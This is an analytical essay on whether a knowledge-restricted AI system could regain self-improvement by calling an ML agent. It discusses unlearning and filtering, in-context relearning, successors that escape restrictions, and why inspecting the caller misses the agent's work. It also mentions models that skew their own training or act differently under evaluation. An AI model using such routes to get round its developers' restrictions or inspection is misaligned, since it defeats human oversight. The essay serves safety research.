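# Tool access to a machine learning agent as a way for restricted AI to regain self-improvement ability

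## Restricted AI systems, machine learning knowledge and agents that build models

A restricted AI system is one that its developers deliberately confine to certain domains of knowledge or ability. For example, a company might build a system for designing battery materials and give it deep knowledge of chemistry and physics but almost none of politics, psychology or computer security. AI safety researchers treat this restriction as a precaution, because a system that lacks certain knowledge cannot easily use it to do harm, whatever its goals turn out to be.

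An AI system that understood machine learning could in principle help to produce a better version of itself, so developers who fear that outcome can try to withhold the subject from it. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes, and nearly all current AI systems come from it. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. But software agents now exist that build machine learning models from a description in ordinary language, and a restricted system with permission to call one may get the models without having the knowledge. This raises the question of whether the tools a system can use should count among its capabilities.

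### The STEM AI proposal

One of the simplest designs for a restricted system is STEM AI, which Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the computation inside a model, to check that it doesn't reason about anything outside those problems. The inspection matters because a model may be able to work out things that are not in its training data.

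Hubinger thought that such a system could be very valuable, since solving problems in areas like protein folding or nanotechnology might bring large economic gains and cures for major illnesses. He was less hopeful about its use in AI safety, because a system whose safety depends on not thinking about humans cannot help align other AI systems with them. Its inventions might also make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. He also warned briefly that a sandboxed model might create other models that do consider things outside the sandbox.

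STEM AI mainly excludes knowledge of people. Hubinger drew on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay "Thoughts on Human Models", which argues that a system with a good model of human judgement may produce work that looks right to its human checkers but isn't, so their approval is no longer an independent audit. Such a model also brings a system close to being able to manipulate people, and it makes the worst results of an ordinary programming error more harmful.

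STEM AI, as Hubinger described it, does not withhold machine learning, which would be a separate step. Machine learning consists of mathematics and engineering, so the sandbox could include it. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, comes closer to such a restriction with its "behaviorist genie", an AI that may not model minds, possibly including its own, beyond an approved class of simple models. The design aims, among other things, to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented there that the idea might become relevant one day but seemed too improbable to work on while more urgent problems remained. A related scheme by Eric Drexler, which the Future of Humanity Institute published as a technical report, would separate the capacity to learn from knowledge of particular domains, then control which knowledge each specialised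 problem-solver receives and keeps.

### How developers withhold knowledge

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In data filtering, developers remove text on a subject before or during this stage, so the model never learns from it. Unlearning adjusts the model after pretraining so that its internal representations of the subject no longer work. Refusal training leaves those representations in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests.

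Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that unlearning and refusal training both leave the capability in the model, where an adversary can bring it back with clever prompts or a little further training. They tested filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the medical ability of a model trained with individual medical tokens removed using about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Performance in biology, the closest neighbouring subject, fell slightly. When they retrained the models on medical text, undoing a leading unlearning method took about a thirteenth as much text as undoing token removal.

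How well a model's ignorance withstands retraining depends on how it is measured. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by interleaving ordinary pretraining with updates that made the model worse at medical text. A model of about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. This is a twentyfold increase, but still only about 0.01 percent of the text on which the model had trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report much stronger resistance. Their filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood retraining on some 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. However, they measured answers to exam-style questions rather than text prediction, so the two results are not directly comparable.

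O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book test, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, since filtering had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to use information they were given. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of a forbidden subject, impaired the use of supplied passages, but it too failed once the researchers combined the passages with retraining.

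These experiments all concern medicine or biology. Machine learning knowledge may be harder to remove without losing related knowledge, because it is closely related to statistics, linear algebra and programming, which a materials-science system would need for its ordinary work.

### Two reasons to withhold machine learning

The more obvious reason to restrict a model's knowledge of machine learning is to remove its ability to build better AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acted on this reason in June 2026, though it limited the model's help rather than erasing its knowledge. In the system card (a document of safety disclosures) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced limits on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of specialised chips. It cited "the ability of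 recent models to accelerate their own development", in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The methods included altering prompts and adjusting the model's internal activity, and users would not be told about them. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the part of the card that Willison quoted.

Fortune (2026) reported an outcry within hours of the release, largely because a researcher could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic soon walked the policy back, as Willison noted in an update, and Fortune said the company had moved to improve its transparency. In this case, the developer limited the model's help with machine learning but left the expertise in the model.

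Developers may also want to keep a system from reasoning about its own training. Such reasoning involves situational awareness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a model's ability to access and use information about itself or the context of its deployment. A model with this ability can behave differently under evaluation than in use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of claims that AI systems scheme, distinguishes a model's general knowledge of how developers evaluate language models from its ability to apply that knowledge to itself. It also cites theoretical work on the danger that a model able to reason about its training procedure might choose its answers to influence how training changes it.

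Removing texts on machine learning from the training data reduces a model's general knowledge of the field. The effect on its ability to apply that knowledge to itself is less certain, because the model may pick up clues about its own situation from its prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes research on whether developers can prevent situational awareness as still at an early stage.

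The two purposes require different tests. To stop a system from reasoning about its training, developers need to check that the system itself lacks machine learning knowledge. An outside tool with that knowledge doesn't undermine this purpose unless it passes some of it back, for instance in the code and logs that accompany a finished model. To stop a system from improving itself, developers need to check what it can get built, whether the expertise is its own or a tool's.

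### From AutoML to ML agents

Attempts to automate model building, known as automated machine learning (AutoML), predate today's language-model agents. A typical AutoML program takes data in a prescribed format, often a table, and searches options that its designers fixed in advance: a few types of model and, for each, a range of settings such as the size of a network or the speed at which it learns. It trains many combinations and keeps the one that scores best on data held back from training. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, observe that such systems need predefined workflows or extensive manual tuning by experts, and that they struggle with data in mixed forms.

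An ML agent writes a program instead of choosing from the menu. It is a language model, or several working together, running in a loop with tools. Given a task description and data, it writes, runs and revises code until it returns a trained machine learning model. One example is MLZero, which Fang and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services.

Suppose a restricted system for materials science has a folder of microscope images of an alloy. A technician has traced the cracks in some of them, and the system needs a model that traces them in the rest. It sends MLZero the folder and a one-sentence description of the task. (The paper's worked example has the same form, with images and "masks" that mark the regions of interest.) MLZero first groups the files and reads samples of them, works out the objective and the criterion of success, and selects a suitable software library. It looks up condensed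 tutorials for that library and writes a Python program and a script to run it. If the program crashes, another component reads the error log, summarises the fault and suggests a repair, and the coding component tries again. This continues until the program runs successfully or MLZero reaches a limit on attempts. The restricted system gets back the traced cracks, the code, the logs and a model ready for use on new images.

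The caller supplied a specification, which consists of the task, the data and the measure of success, and MLZero can infer part of even that from the files. The caller did not supply expertise, meaning knowledge of how to build and train a model, and it never chose a type of network or a learning rate.

MLZero has not broken completely with AutoML, because it still picks from libraries that its developers have connected to it, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that many test tasks fall outside what those libraries can handle. *MLE-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025) describes a Google agent of the same name that has a wider choice because it searches the web for suitable models before it writes any code. It can therefore use methods that its underlying language model would not have proposed unaided. The agent then switches off parts of its program one at a time to find the part that matters most,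 and concentrates its revisions there. Later it merges several candidate solutions into one. A separate checker looks for data leakage, in which information from the test data slips into training. How often any such agent succeeds depends heavily on the task.

### Four senses of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" covers several changes with very different requirements. The mildest is gaining a component model, a new model built for one task that the caller then uses as a tool, such as the crack-tracing model. The caller gains a new ability without any change to its own weights. This requires a specification, suitable data, a modest amount of computing power (Fang and colleagues allowed each agent three hours per dataset) and a connection through which the caller can run the new model.

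A system might instead change its own harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. This involves no training, but the system needs some programming skill and permission to edit the software it runs in. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* says that harnesses, document retrieval and extra reasoning at the time of use have markedly improved what language models can do. It emphasizes that humans invented all of these, so the gains are evidence that harness changes are powerful, but not that AI systems can make them alone.

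To retrain its own weights, a model needs a copy of them, training data, a program to run the training and the authority to put the new version into service. The retraining can take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on biological text in about seventeen hours on two graphics processors. Getting the weights is often harder, since a model that runs on a company's servers does not ordinarily have access to them. An ML agent could not retrain the model unless someone gave the agent those weights.

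In June 2026, Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a successor, a new general system meant to replace or outdo the caller. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* describes the warning as one about a system that designs and trains its own successors. *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve*, a Reuters report by Babu (2026), adds that Anthropic said securing and monitoring such systems would then matter much more. Building a successor requires far more resources than retraining an existing model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some 1,800 times the text in their retraining runs, and did not try to match the best models of the same size. A successor at the frontier also needs chips, electricity and fast connections between machines on a large scale, and Anthropic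 says these may now constrain progress more than intelligence does.

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler held that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing growth in AI capability, is to automate research and development, and that self-transforming agents have no natural role in it. The limits on Claude Fable 5 similarly focused on development. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, they covered the development of frontier language models and not AI research in general, so a request for something like the crack-tracing model would have fallen outside them.

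## The argument that tool access restores the withheld ability

The argument that an ML agent can undo the restriction on its caller has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The caller lacks machine learning expertise.
2. The ML agent has that expertise.
3. Writing a specification takes far less expertise than doing the work it describes.
4. Therefore, the caller and the ML agent together can do what the developers meant to stop the caller from doing.

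The three premises are empirical. Each may hold for one combination of caller, agent and task but fail for another, so researchers can only test them on particular systems. The conclusion also depends on the caller's permissions and on whether the agent's work counts as part of what the caller can do.

### Testing the premises

The premise that the caller lacks expertise assumes that the restriction worked. If it didn't, the developers have a more basic problem, since the caller could do some of the model building itself and write better specifications for the rest. Doubting the premise therefore means doubting that the restriction worked, which doesn't weaken the argument.

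There are good reasons for such doubts. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that "particular domain capabilities can often be derived from more general architectures". A general AI has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers can't simply set the two abilities at different levels. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), Drexler (2015) proposed separating learning from knowledge by having a powerful AI produce the smallest system that could still learn in general. Developers would then teach copies only what their jobs required. The small system would not include vocabulary or most of biology, because no system can work them out without outside information. Drexler presumed that whatever it had to keep would fall within the formal sciences, by which he meant mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and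 systems science. Machine learning draws on most of these fields, so his method would probably be better at excluding knowledge of politics than knowledge of machine learning.

The argument requires only that the ML agent return working models often enough, not that it understand machine learning deeply. The agent can look up information it lacks, as MLE-STAR does. But it also needs a place to run code, processors to train on and permission to download software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, stresses that a model can't necessarily perform an action it can describe in text.

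The claim that writing a specification takes little expertise is harder to assess. MLZero's one-sentence task descriptions lend it some support, but in a benchmark people have already gathered suitable data and decided what counts as success. An appendix to Drexler's report describes how the division of labour might work in AI systems for engineering. One component would discuss requirements with the user and produce annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A "specification generator" would turn these into a formal description of the task, and separate components would then propose designs, test them in simulation and score them. Drexler held that the components facing the user would play no part in the engineering itself. However, nobody had built such a system, and the proposal does not establish how little expertise the specifying side would need. The specification generator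 would also have to flag requirements that were ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy, which suggests that Drexler did not expect users to get them right the first time.

The caller must also recognise when a problem calls for a machine learning model. Researchers have trained language models to choose among particular tools, such as a calculator or a translation service, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that this work doesn't show that models can use tools reliably in general. A caller with no knowledge of machine learning might not realise that it could turn a table of measurements into a predictor. A few sentences in its prompt about what the ML agent does would probably fix this, but they would also tell the caller a little about the subject that its developers withheld.

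Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the caller has permission to send its data to the agent and to use what comes back. Developers can withdraw that permission. If they grant it, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason to accept the conclusion, because it argues that assessments should often cover the complete deployed system, including its tools and credentials. In its example, a system that can read a database but not change it may still contribute to harm if its outputs go to another system with broader permissions. An ML agent could be that other system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a mathematical treatment of combined AI systems, also counts tools and outside services as capabilities, and allows for capabilities that two components produce only together.

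### Earlier forms of the argument

The argument about ML agents appears to have no standard published statement, but several writers on AI safety have made parts of it.

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, which reflects the views of AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a powerful AI built from algorithms people understand that does not extensively modify itself. Its developers would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was working on. Many safety problems would then become much simpler, including limiting dangerous capabilities. But according to the entry, intending to build such a system is "insufficient" to ensure that it won't extensively modify itself. Humans can't modify their own brain functions either, but they wanted to think about arithmetic differently than they did by default, so they built calculators from other objects. An AI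 with a large gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might do something similar, and even constant supervision might miss some cases.

The calculator is a good analogy for a component model, since it gives its user a new ability and leaves the brain as it was. There are two differences, though. The people who invented calculators had to understand arithmetic and mechanics, whereas a system that calls an ML agent is more like someone who buys a calculator. The Arbital entry is also about a system that is dissatisfied with its own way of thinking. A caller needs no such dissatisfaction to order a component model, because an ordinary work task can be reason enough. (In the comments under the entry, one objection is that self-modification doesn't differ meaningfully from AI systems designing AI.)

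In his discussion of STEM AI, Hubinger wrote that keeping a model from considering anything outside its sandbox isn't quite enough, since the model could still create other models that would. In a footnote, he described this as the problem of "forwarding" safety guarantees, because developers who have established that a model is safe in some respect also need the same to be true of any model it produces. Hubinger regarded forwarding as a difficulty for every scheme of inner alignment, the effort to make sure that a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. He thought it especially serious for STEM AI, whose safety depends on what the model leaves out of consideration.

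The footnote cites a section of *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier post on the same research. The post describes a hypothetical model that has learned to carry out a training procedure of its own. Its developers might have a strong guarantee that the model won't deceive them, but no such guarantee about the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that this procedure produces. A deceptive model could even skew the procedure to favour policies aligned with itself.

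Neither the Arbital entry nor Hubinger's paper discusses ML agents. In both, the system makes the new tool or model itself, so it needs the skills to do so. A developer might therefore hope to solve Hubinger's problem by withholding machine learning skills from a STEM AI so that it could not create other models. The ML agent argument is an objection to this plan.

Drexler came closest to the general point. He expected developers to combine narrow specialists because they are of limited use alone, as engineering teams and market economies combine people with different skills. He saw that this could mean "composing safe components to build risky systems". In his summary, he added that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, because a combination of specialists might have effectively unconstrained capabilities. But Drexler was writing about specialists that developers choose and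 connect, whereas an ML agent can add new ones at the caller's request, so the developers may not know in advance which components the system will have.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could credibly commit itself to restraint in its use of AI, describes a parallel problem. Even if an AI system is guaranteed not to do something, it might still help develop a successor without that limit. One possible remedy is to let the system assist with AI development only in ways that preserve the guarantee. The paper suggests that this would probably be difficult, since developers already struggle to steer the behaviour of a single system and would presumably find it harder still to make that behaviour last over many generations.

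### Two requests from a materials-science system

Suppose a company runs a materials-science system that has no machine learning knowledge but has permission to call an ML agent. The system has 40,000 labelled measurements, each pairing a crystal's composition and structure with the temperature at which it broke down. It first asks the agent for a model that predicts the stability of new crystals. Some weeks later, it asks the agent for a system that does the same job as the materials-science system with fewer errors.

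| | Predictor of crystal stability | System that does the caller's job with fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller supplies | The 40,000 measurements, the property to predict and the largest acceptable error | A description of its job, records of its past work with corrections, and a test for errors |
| What the ML agent supplies | The type of model, the training code, the training run and a check of the results | A general model to start from, more training data, the training code, a harness and a check of the results |
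| What else is necessary | A modest amount of computing power and permission to run the predictor | Far more computing power, and authority to put the new system into service |
| Sense of self-improvement | A component model | A successor, if the product is general enough to replace the caller |

The caller's knowledge of chemistry covers nearly everything in the specification for the stability predictor, but the test is difficult to design. The measurements may include many near-copies, such as the same compound measured by several laboratories. If the ML agent sets aside 4,000 measurements at random for the test, many of those crystals will have close relatives among the 36,000 used for training. The predictor could then score well on the test by relying on memorized training data, but do badly on an unfamiliar family of crystals.

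The remedy is to set aside whole families of related crystals. This takes knowledge of chemistry to identify the families and knowledge of machine learning to see why they matter. The caller knows only the chemistry. The ML agent may know both, but it would need to notice the problem in the data or ask about it. So even in this easy case, a specification that takes little expertise to write may not be a good one.

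If the predictor works, the caller can screen far more candidate materials than before, which improves the caller only in the mildest sense. The company would probably welcome the extra screening and may have connected the ML agent for that purpose.

A request for a better version of the caller is as easy to write, but much harder to fulfil. The 40,000 measurements cover one property of crystals, whereas the caller's job may include reading papers, proposing compounds and planning experiments. The caller also needs laboratory results or corrections from people to identify its errors. It can't rely on its own judgement, because it presumably assessed its wrong answers as correct when it gave them.

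An ML agent given such a request might do something less ambitious than build a successor. It could train several more component models or, if it had the access, rewrite the caller's harness or retrain the caller's weights. The same request could therefore lead to self-improvement in any of the four senses, and the result would depend more on what the agent can access than on how the request is worded.

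If the ML agent builds a successor, its easiest starting point would be an existing general language model, which other developers had probably trained on unfiltered text. The successor would then have machine learning knowledge from the outset. The request for fewer errors wouldn't rule this out, and the caller could hardly specify that its replacement must lack machine learning knowledge, since the caller itself knows nothing about the subject. This is a practical case of the forwarding problem. The company restricted the caller, but the restriction doesn't pass to the successor unless someone imposes it again.

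The caller might have reasons to be wary of ordering a successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical account of agents that are part of the world they act on, treats building a trustworthy successor as a hard problem for both humans and AI systems. An agent that cannot specify its goals exactly can't easily guarantee that its successor will serve them. The paper also rejects a sharp division between improving oneself and building something else, because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

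Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, developed this caution into an economic model. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, so that it faces the same problem of control over them that humans face with AI. In his definition, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem when three conditions hold:

- The new AI's interests differ from those of the agent that switched it on.
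- The new AI wants more resources than the total held by all agents no stronger than that agent.
- The new AI is more powerful than that agent.

The new AI would then take everything its employer had. Gans concluded that an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would refuse to switch on an AI whose goal was to accumulate power, even if the paperclip AI needed that power to get more resources.

This result offers little reassurance about the materials-science system. It does not apply to the stability predictor, which has no interests and seizes no resources. It might apply to a successor, but Gans assumed an AI that understands how to improve itself and all the implications of doing so, and a system without machine learning knowledge does not fit that description. The restriction may remove the understanding that would make the caller cautious, and a replacement that does the same job may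 appear to the caller to have the same interests.

### Regained ability and regained expertise

According to the argument, the caller regains an ability. Once the ML agent delivers the stability predictor, the materials-science system can predict which crystals will break down, but it can't explain how to train such a model or build another by itself. To regain expertise, it would have to learn from what the agent sends back, which could include commented training code, logs of failed attempts, and a report on why one type of model did better than another.

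Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe how such learning could happen. Language models are capable of in-context learning, which means that they can pick up a task from the text in front of them without any change to their weights. Knowledge that developers have removed from a model can therefore return through its prompt. Suppose that M is the original model, X̂ is the forbidden knowledge and M̂ is the model after unlearning. With a suitable prompt, the two behave alike:

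M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. A model might define a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Developers who make the model forget tigers must leave "big" and "striped" in place, or the model can no longer reason about zebras. Anyone can then restore the concept of a tiger with a one-line definition. The same definition would work on a model that never encountered tigers in training, which is the best result any unlearning method could achieve. Similarly, a reader could reconstruct much of machine learning from statistics and programming.

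Shumailov and colleagues make a conceptual argument, without experiments, about an adversary who deliberately supplies the missing knowledge. An ML agent could supply it during its ordinary work. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues is some evidence that filtered models can use knowledge supplied this way, but a caller that had read the code for one stability predictor would have to apply it to a different problem, which is much harder than finding an answer in a passage. Developers can also add safeguards against this kind of learning, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted in-context attacks better. It isn't clear how well this would work for machine learning, because scrambling a model's use of machine learning text might also damage its ability to do ordinary programming.

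Expertise that exists only in the prompt disappears when the session ends, unless the harness saves notes or the developers later train the caller on its own records. Drexler proposed preventing retention by restarting a system from the same stored state for every task. This would stop a caller from accumulating expertise, but it might still gain abilities. His engineering system includes a catalogue of successful designs, so it can build on past work without a general memory. If a company kept finished component models in such a catalogue, a caller that retained nothing between tasks would still have more tools each time it started.

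Developers could also limit what the ML agent returns. If the materials-science system received only predicted temperatures, with no code or logs, it would have the ability but almost no way to acquire the expertise. Drexler suggested such fixed interfaces, which accept task descriptions and return results in the domain's terms. However, the caller could then not check the agent's work for mistakes, such as a test set full of near-copies. Shumailov and colleagues likewise conclude that developers must filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to be imperfect because the meaning of a text depends on its context.

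These measures help keep the caller from reasoning about its own training, but they do much less to prevent self-improvement. A caller can use a component model, or be replaced by a successor, without understanding how either works.

### Why inspecting the caller does not cover the agent's work

In the crystal example, the materials-science system would rightly pass the kind of inspection that STEM AI relies on, because its internal computation concerns crystals, temperatures and acceptable errors while it writes its request for a predictor. The ML agent, a separate model that may run on another company's servers, chooses the type of network and the learning rate. Tools that inspect the materials-science system's weights and activity cannot detect that reasoning.

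Hubinger proposed two ways to deal with models that a STEM AI might create. Developers could try to prevent such a model from running any search or optimisation process of its own, or they could ensure that any such process was myopic, meaning that it judged each output by a fixed standard instead of by its later consequences. Both constrain only the computation inside the model, so a model that runs no internal search can still send a request to an ML agent that spends hours searching for the best program.

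A further difficulty is that the component model doesn't exist when the developers approve the caller. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests that an overseer could look back through earlier versions of a model, find when unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and retrain from just before then. But a model from an ML agent has a separate training history, so the developers would need the agent's records instead of the caller's earlier versions.

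Inspecting the caller still has some uses. If developers inspect it again after the ML agent has returned code and logs, they may learn whether it has begun to pick up machine learning. They might also find that it asked for a successor to escape its restriction. But it could equally have asked only to reduce its errors, in which case there would be no bad intention to find.

To cover the agent's work, developers would have to examine the ML agent and each model it returns. The company in the example may not have access to the agent's weights, especially if it rents the agent from another firm. The company could test a small stability predictor fairly thoroughly against new laboratory measurements and run it in isolation. A successor would need the same full safety examination as any new general system, beginning with whether it has the machine learning knowledge that the company withheld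 from the original.

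## Whether the ML agent is a separate system

A developer could accept every premise of this argument and still hold that the materials-science system remains restricted, because the ML agent is a separate system. The agent has its own weights and often its own operator, who can train it to refuse some requests, log the rest and cut off customers who misuse it. On this view, the materials-science system doesn't gain ML expertise by ordering a stability predictor from the agent, just as a hospital doesn't learn how to run blood tests by sending samples to an outside laboratory. The developer would leave any remaining risk to the agent's operator.

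In many arrangements, the ML agent is a separate system. How reassuring that is depends on what the operator does, because an agent that builds whatever its callers request is just as separate as one that sometimes refuses.

### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for building advanced AI out of separate systems. Drexler expected a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task for a person or another program. One of these services would develop new ones. Much work on AI safety at the time instead assumed a single agent that would rewrite itself until it far exceeded human ability.

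Drexler based this on how AI research is divided into loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires universal competence, so a specialised tool can take over each one once the tool is good enough. By 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still defined the range of options. He reasoned that if AI can come to automate any human task, it can automate any task in AI research. AI technology could then improve at an accelerating pace without any one system improving itself.

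He also saw practical advantages in keeping a system separate from its developer. A translation service does not need the machinery that trained it. Its developers can use far more data and computation in training than the service needs in operation, and they can test a fixed product thoroughly before releasing it. Upgrades also work better from outside. For example, a central service can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better version and send it to all of them.

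Drexler doubted that anyone would have a strong reason to build the self-improving agent. Its developers would first need tools that were very good at AI development. They could use those tools to get any service the agent might have provided, with people able to inspect and redirect each step. Putting the tools inside one opaque agent would make the work harder and add little value. He also expected efficiency to keep components narrow, since optimising a component for one bounded task tends to eliminate effort spent on anything else.

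One worry about this plan is that human oversight would slow research down, so competitors would drop it. Drexler answered that people can oversee research without performing steps in it. They can guide it by setting objectives and evaluating results. They can also monitor the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, and intervene if something looks dangerous. Neither has to delay the research. Products that act directly on the world would need closer human involvement, but he considered this part of the job, because developers have to find out what people want.

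Under Drexler's model, an ML agent could even support a restriction. According to Drexler, a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will tend not to develop the same capability internally, so whenever it needs that capability it will have to call a resource its developers can identify. A materials-science system with an ML agent would have less need to learn machine learning, and its calls would leave a record. Developers could check that record for calls that don't fit the system's job. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service that could help synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

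### Who directs the services

These are good reasons to build AI from separate components, but they don't show that a restriction on one component will hold. Drexler's model relies on human direction. He expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results. But when a restricted system calls an ML agent, that system, rather than a person, describes the task, and it may be the only one to evaluate the results.

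In his own analysis, he also gave little weight to the boundary between a system and its tools. He argued that internal and external capabilities in a computer need not differ in kind, because developing a capability means building a system that provides it, and the builder need not change. He thought "self modification" could be a natural name for the process when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal. If a caller has an ML agent build its successor, and the successor automatically replaces the caller, the process comes close to this description even if a different company runs the agent.

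Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. If generality belongs to the whole system, it makes sense to assess the abilities of the system as well as those of each service. He had conceded in 2019 that the services would include building dangerous agents, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. In the later essay, he wrote that under his model such agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

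Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler, thought that services might well replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

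One difficulty is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share that impression. He expected systems that learned their own internal divisions to outperform systems made of parts with roles people could understand. Calling the parts "services" would then offer no protection, because by a loose enough definition each lobe of the human brain is a service.

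When the materials-science system requests a stability predictor, the work divides well because the system can give the ML agent most of what it needs at the start. To produce a good successor to the materials-science system, the two would have to exchange much more information about how that system works and where it fails, and the boundary between them would restrict less.

Ngo also pointed out that something has to choose and combine the services. A service trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. A caller that decides which component models to order and how to combine them plays a modest version of this role.

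In his 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah considers whether the entire collection is one agent. The collection certainly looks generally intelligent, but the word "agent" usually implies a consistent pursuit of goals. According to Ngo, Drexler held that a group of goal-directed systems need not behave like one goal-directed system, because its members can compete with and criticise each other. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a single hostile agent. It is less relevant to a restriction on self-improvement, because a collection can produce a better AI system without a common goal.

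### Systems that share a base model

Drexler published his report just before developers began to adapt a few large pretrained models, called foundation models, to a wide range of jobs. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services), Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that Drexler's account should be updated to reflect this change. He had read the report as saying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Barnett expected almost every AI system to be a modified version of one of a few base models, so a fault in a base model could spread throughout the economy. He thought that relying on so few base models might also make development easier to control, which would roughly offset the danger.

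If a caller and an ML agent come from the same base model, a request that gets past one system's safeguards is more likely to get past the other's. A company can build both systems from one base model if it restricts the caller through refusal training or unlearning. If it instead filters machine learning out of the caller's pretraining data, it needs a different base model for the ML agent, because the agent needs the knowledge that the filter removed. The two models may still share much of their other training data.

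In the comments under his post, Barnett and a commenter disagreed about whether many copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, amounted to one entity. The commenter said they did for practical purposes, because the copies had the same memories, nearly the same values and no internal factions. Barnett replied that the copies did not coordinate to achieve long-term goals, and that GPT-4 was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. The commenter judged unity by what the copies had in common, while Barnett judged it by how they acted. A caller and an ML agent could be separate by either standard and still produce a successor together.

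### Self-modification and AI systems that design AI

In a comment on the Arbital entry about AI that doesn't extensively modify itself, Paul Christiano wrote that he saw "no meaningful distinction" between self-modification and AI systems designing and implementing AI. Developers already work with powerful computational tools, and he expected these to improve until human involvement no longer helped. Better tools might leave people with either more or less understanding and control of the resulting systems. The danger, in his view, was that AI systems would become extremely good at building capable AI but remain much worse at helping people control it.

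On this view, a rule that forbids a system to modify itself but lets it call an ML agent does nothing about the underlying danger. But Christiano's comment does not fully support the tool-access argument, because he also held that if developers can control one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's AI does not make control significantly harder. If an AI builds new systems against its developers' wishes, he said, the developers have already lost control, and the new systems don't make the loss worse.

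This last point applies less well to a restricted system, because its developers limit its knowledge partly out of uncertainty about its goals. They might be able to recover if a materials-science system with narrow abilities had bad goals, but they might not if a more capable successor had the same goals. Christiano allowed for something similar, writing that if AI can advance extremely quickly, the possibility of self-modification might turn a local failure into a catastrophe.

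A commenter in the same thread defended the distinction with the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that achieved some self-improvement but left all the problems of control to Lenat. The commenter conceded that a neural network in training could be described as "improving itself", but said that such training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is happening. The commenter's criterion was whether existing methods of inspection and control still work on the result. This is a more useful test than asking whether the builder and the product are the same system. The stability predictor would probably pass it, but a successor might not, and because of the forwarding problem, a caller that passes inspection would be no guarantee.

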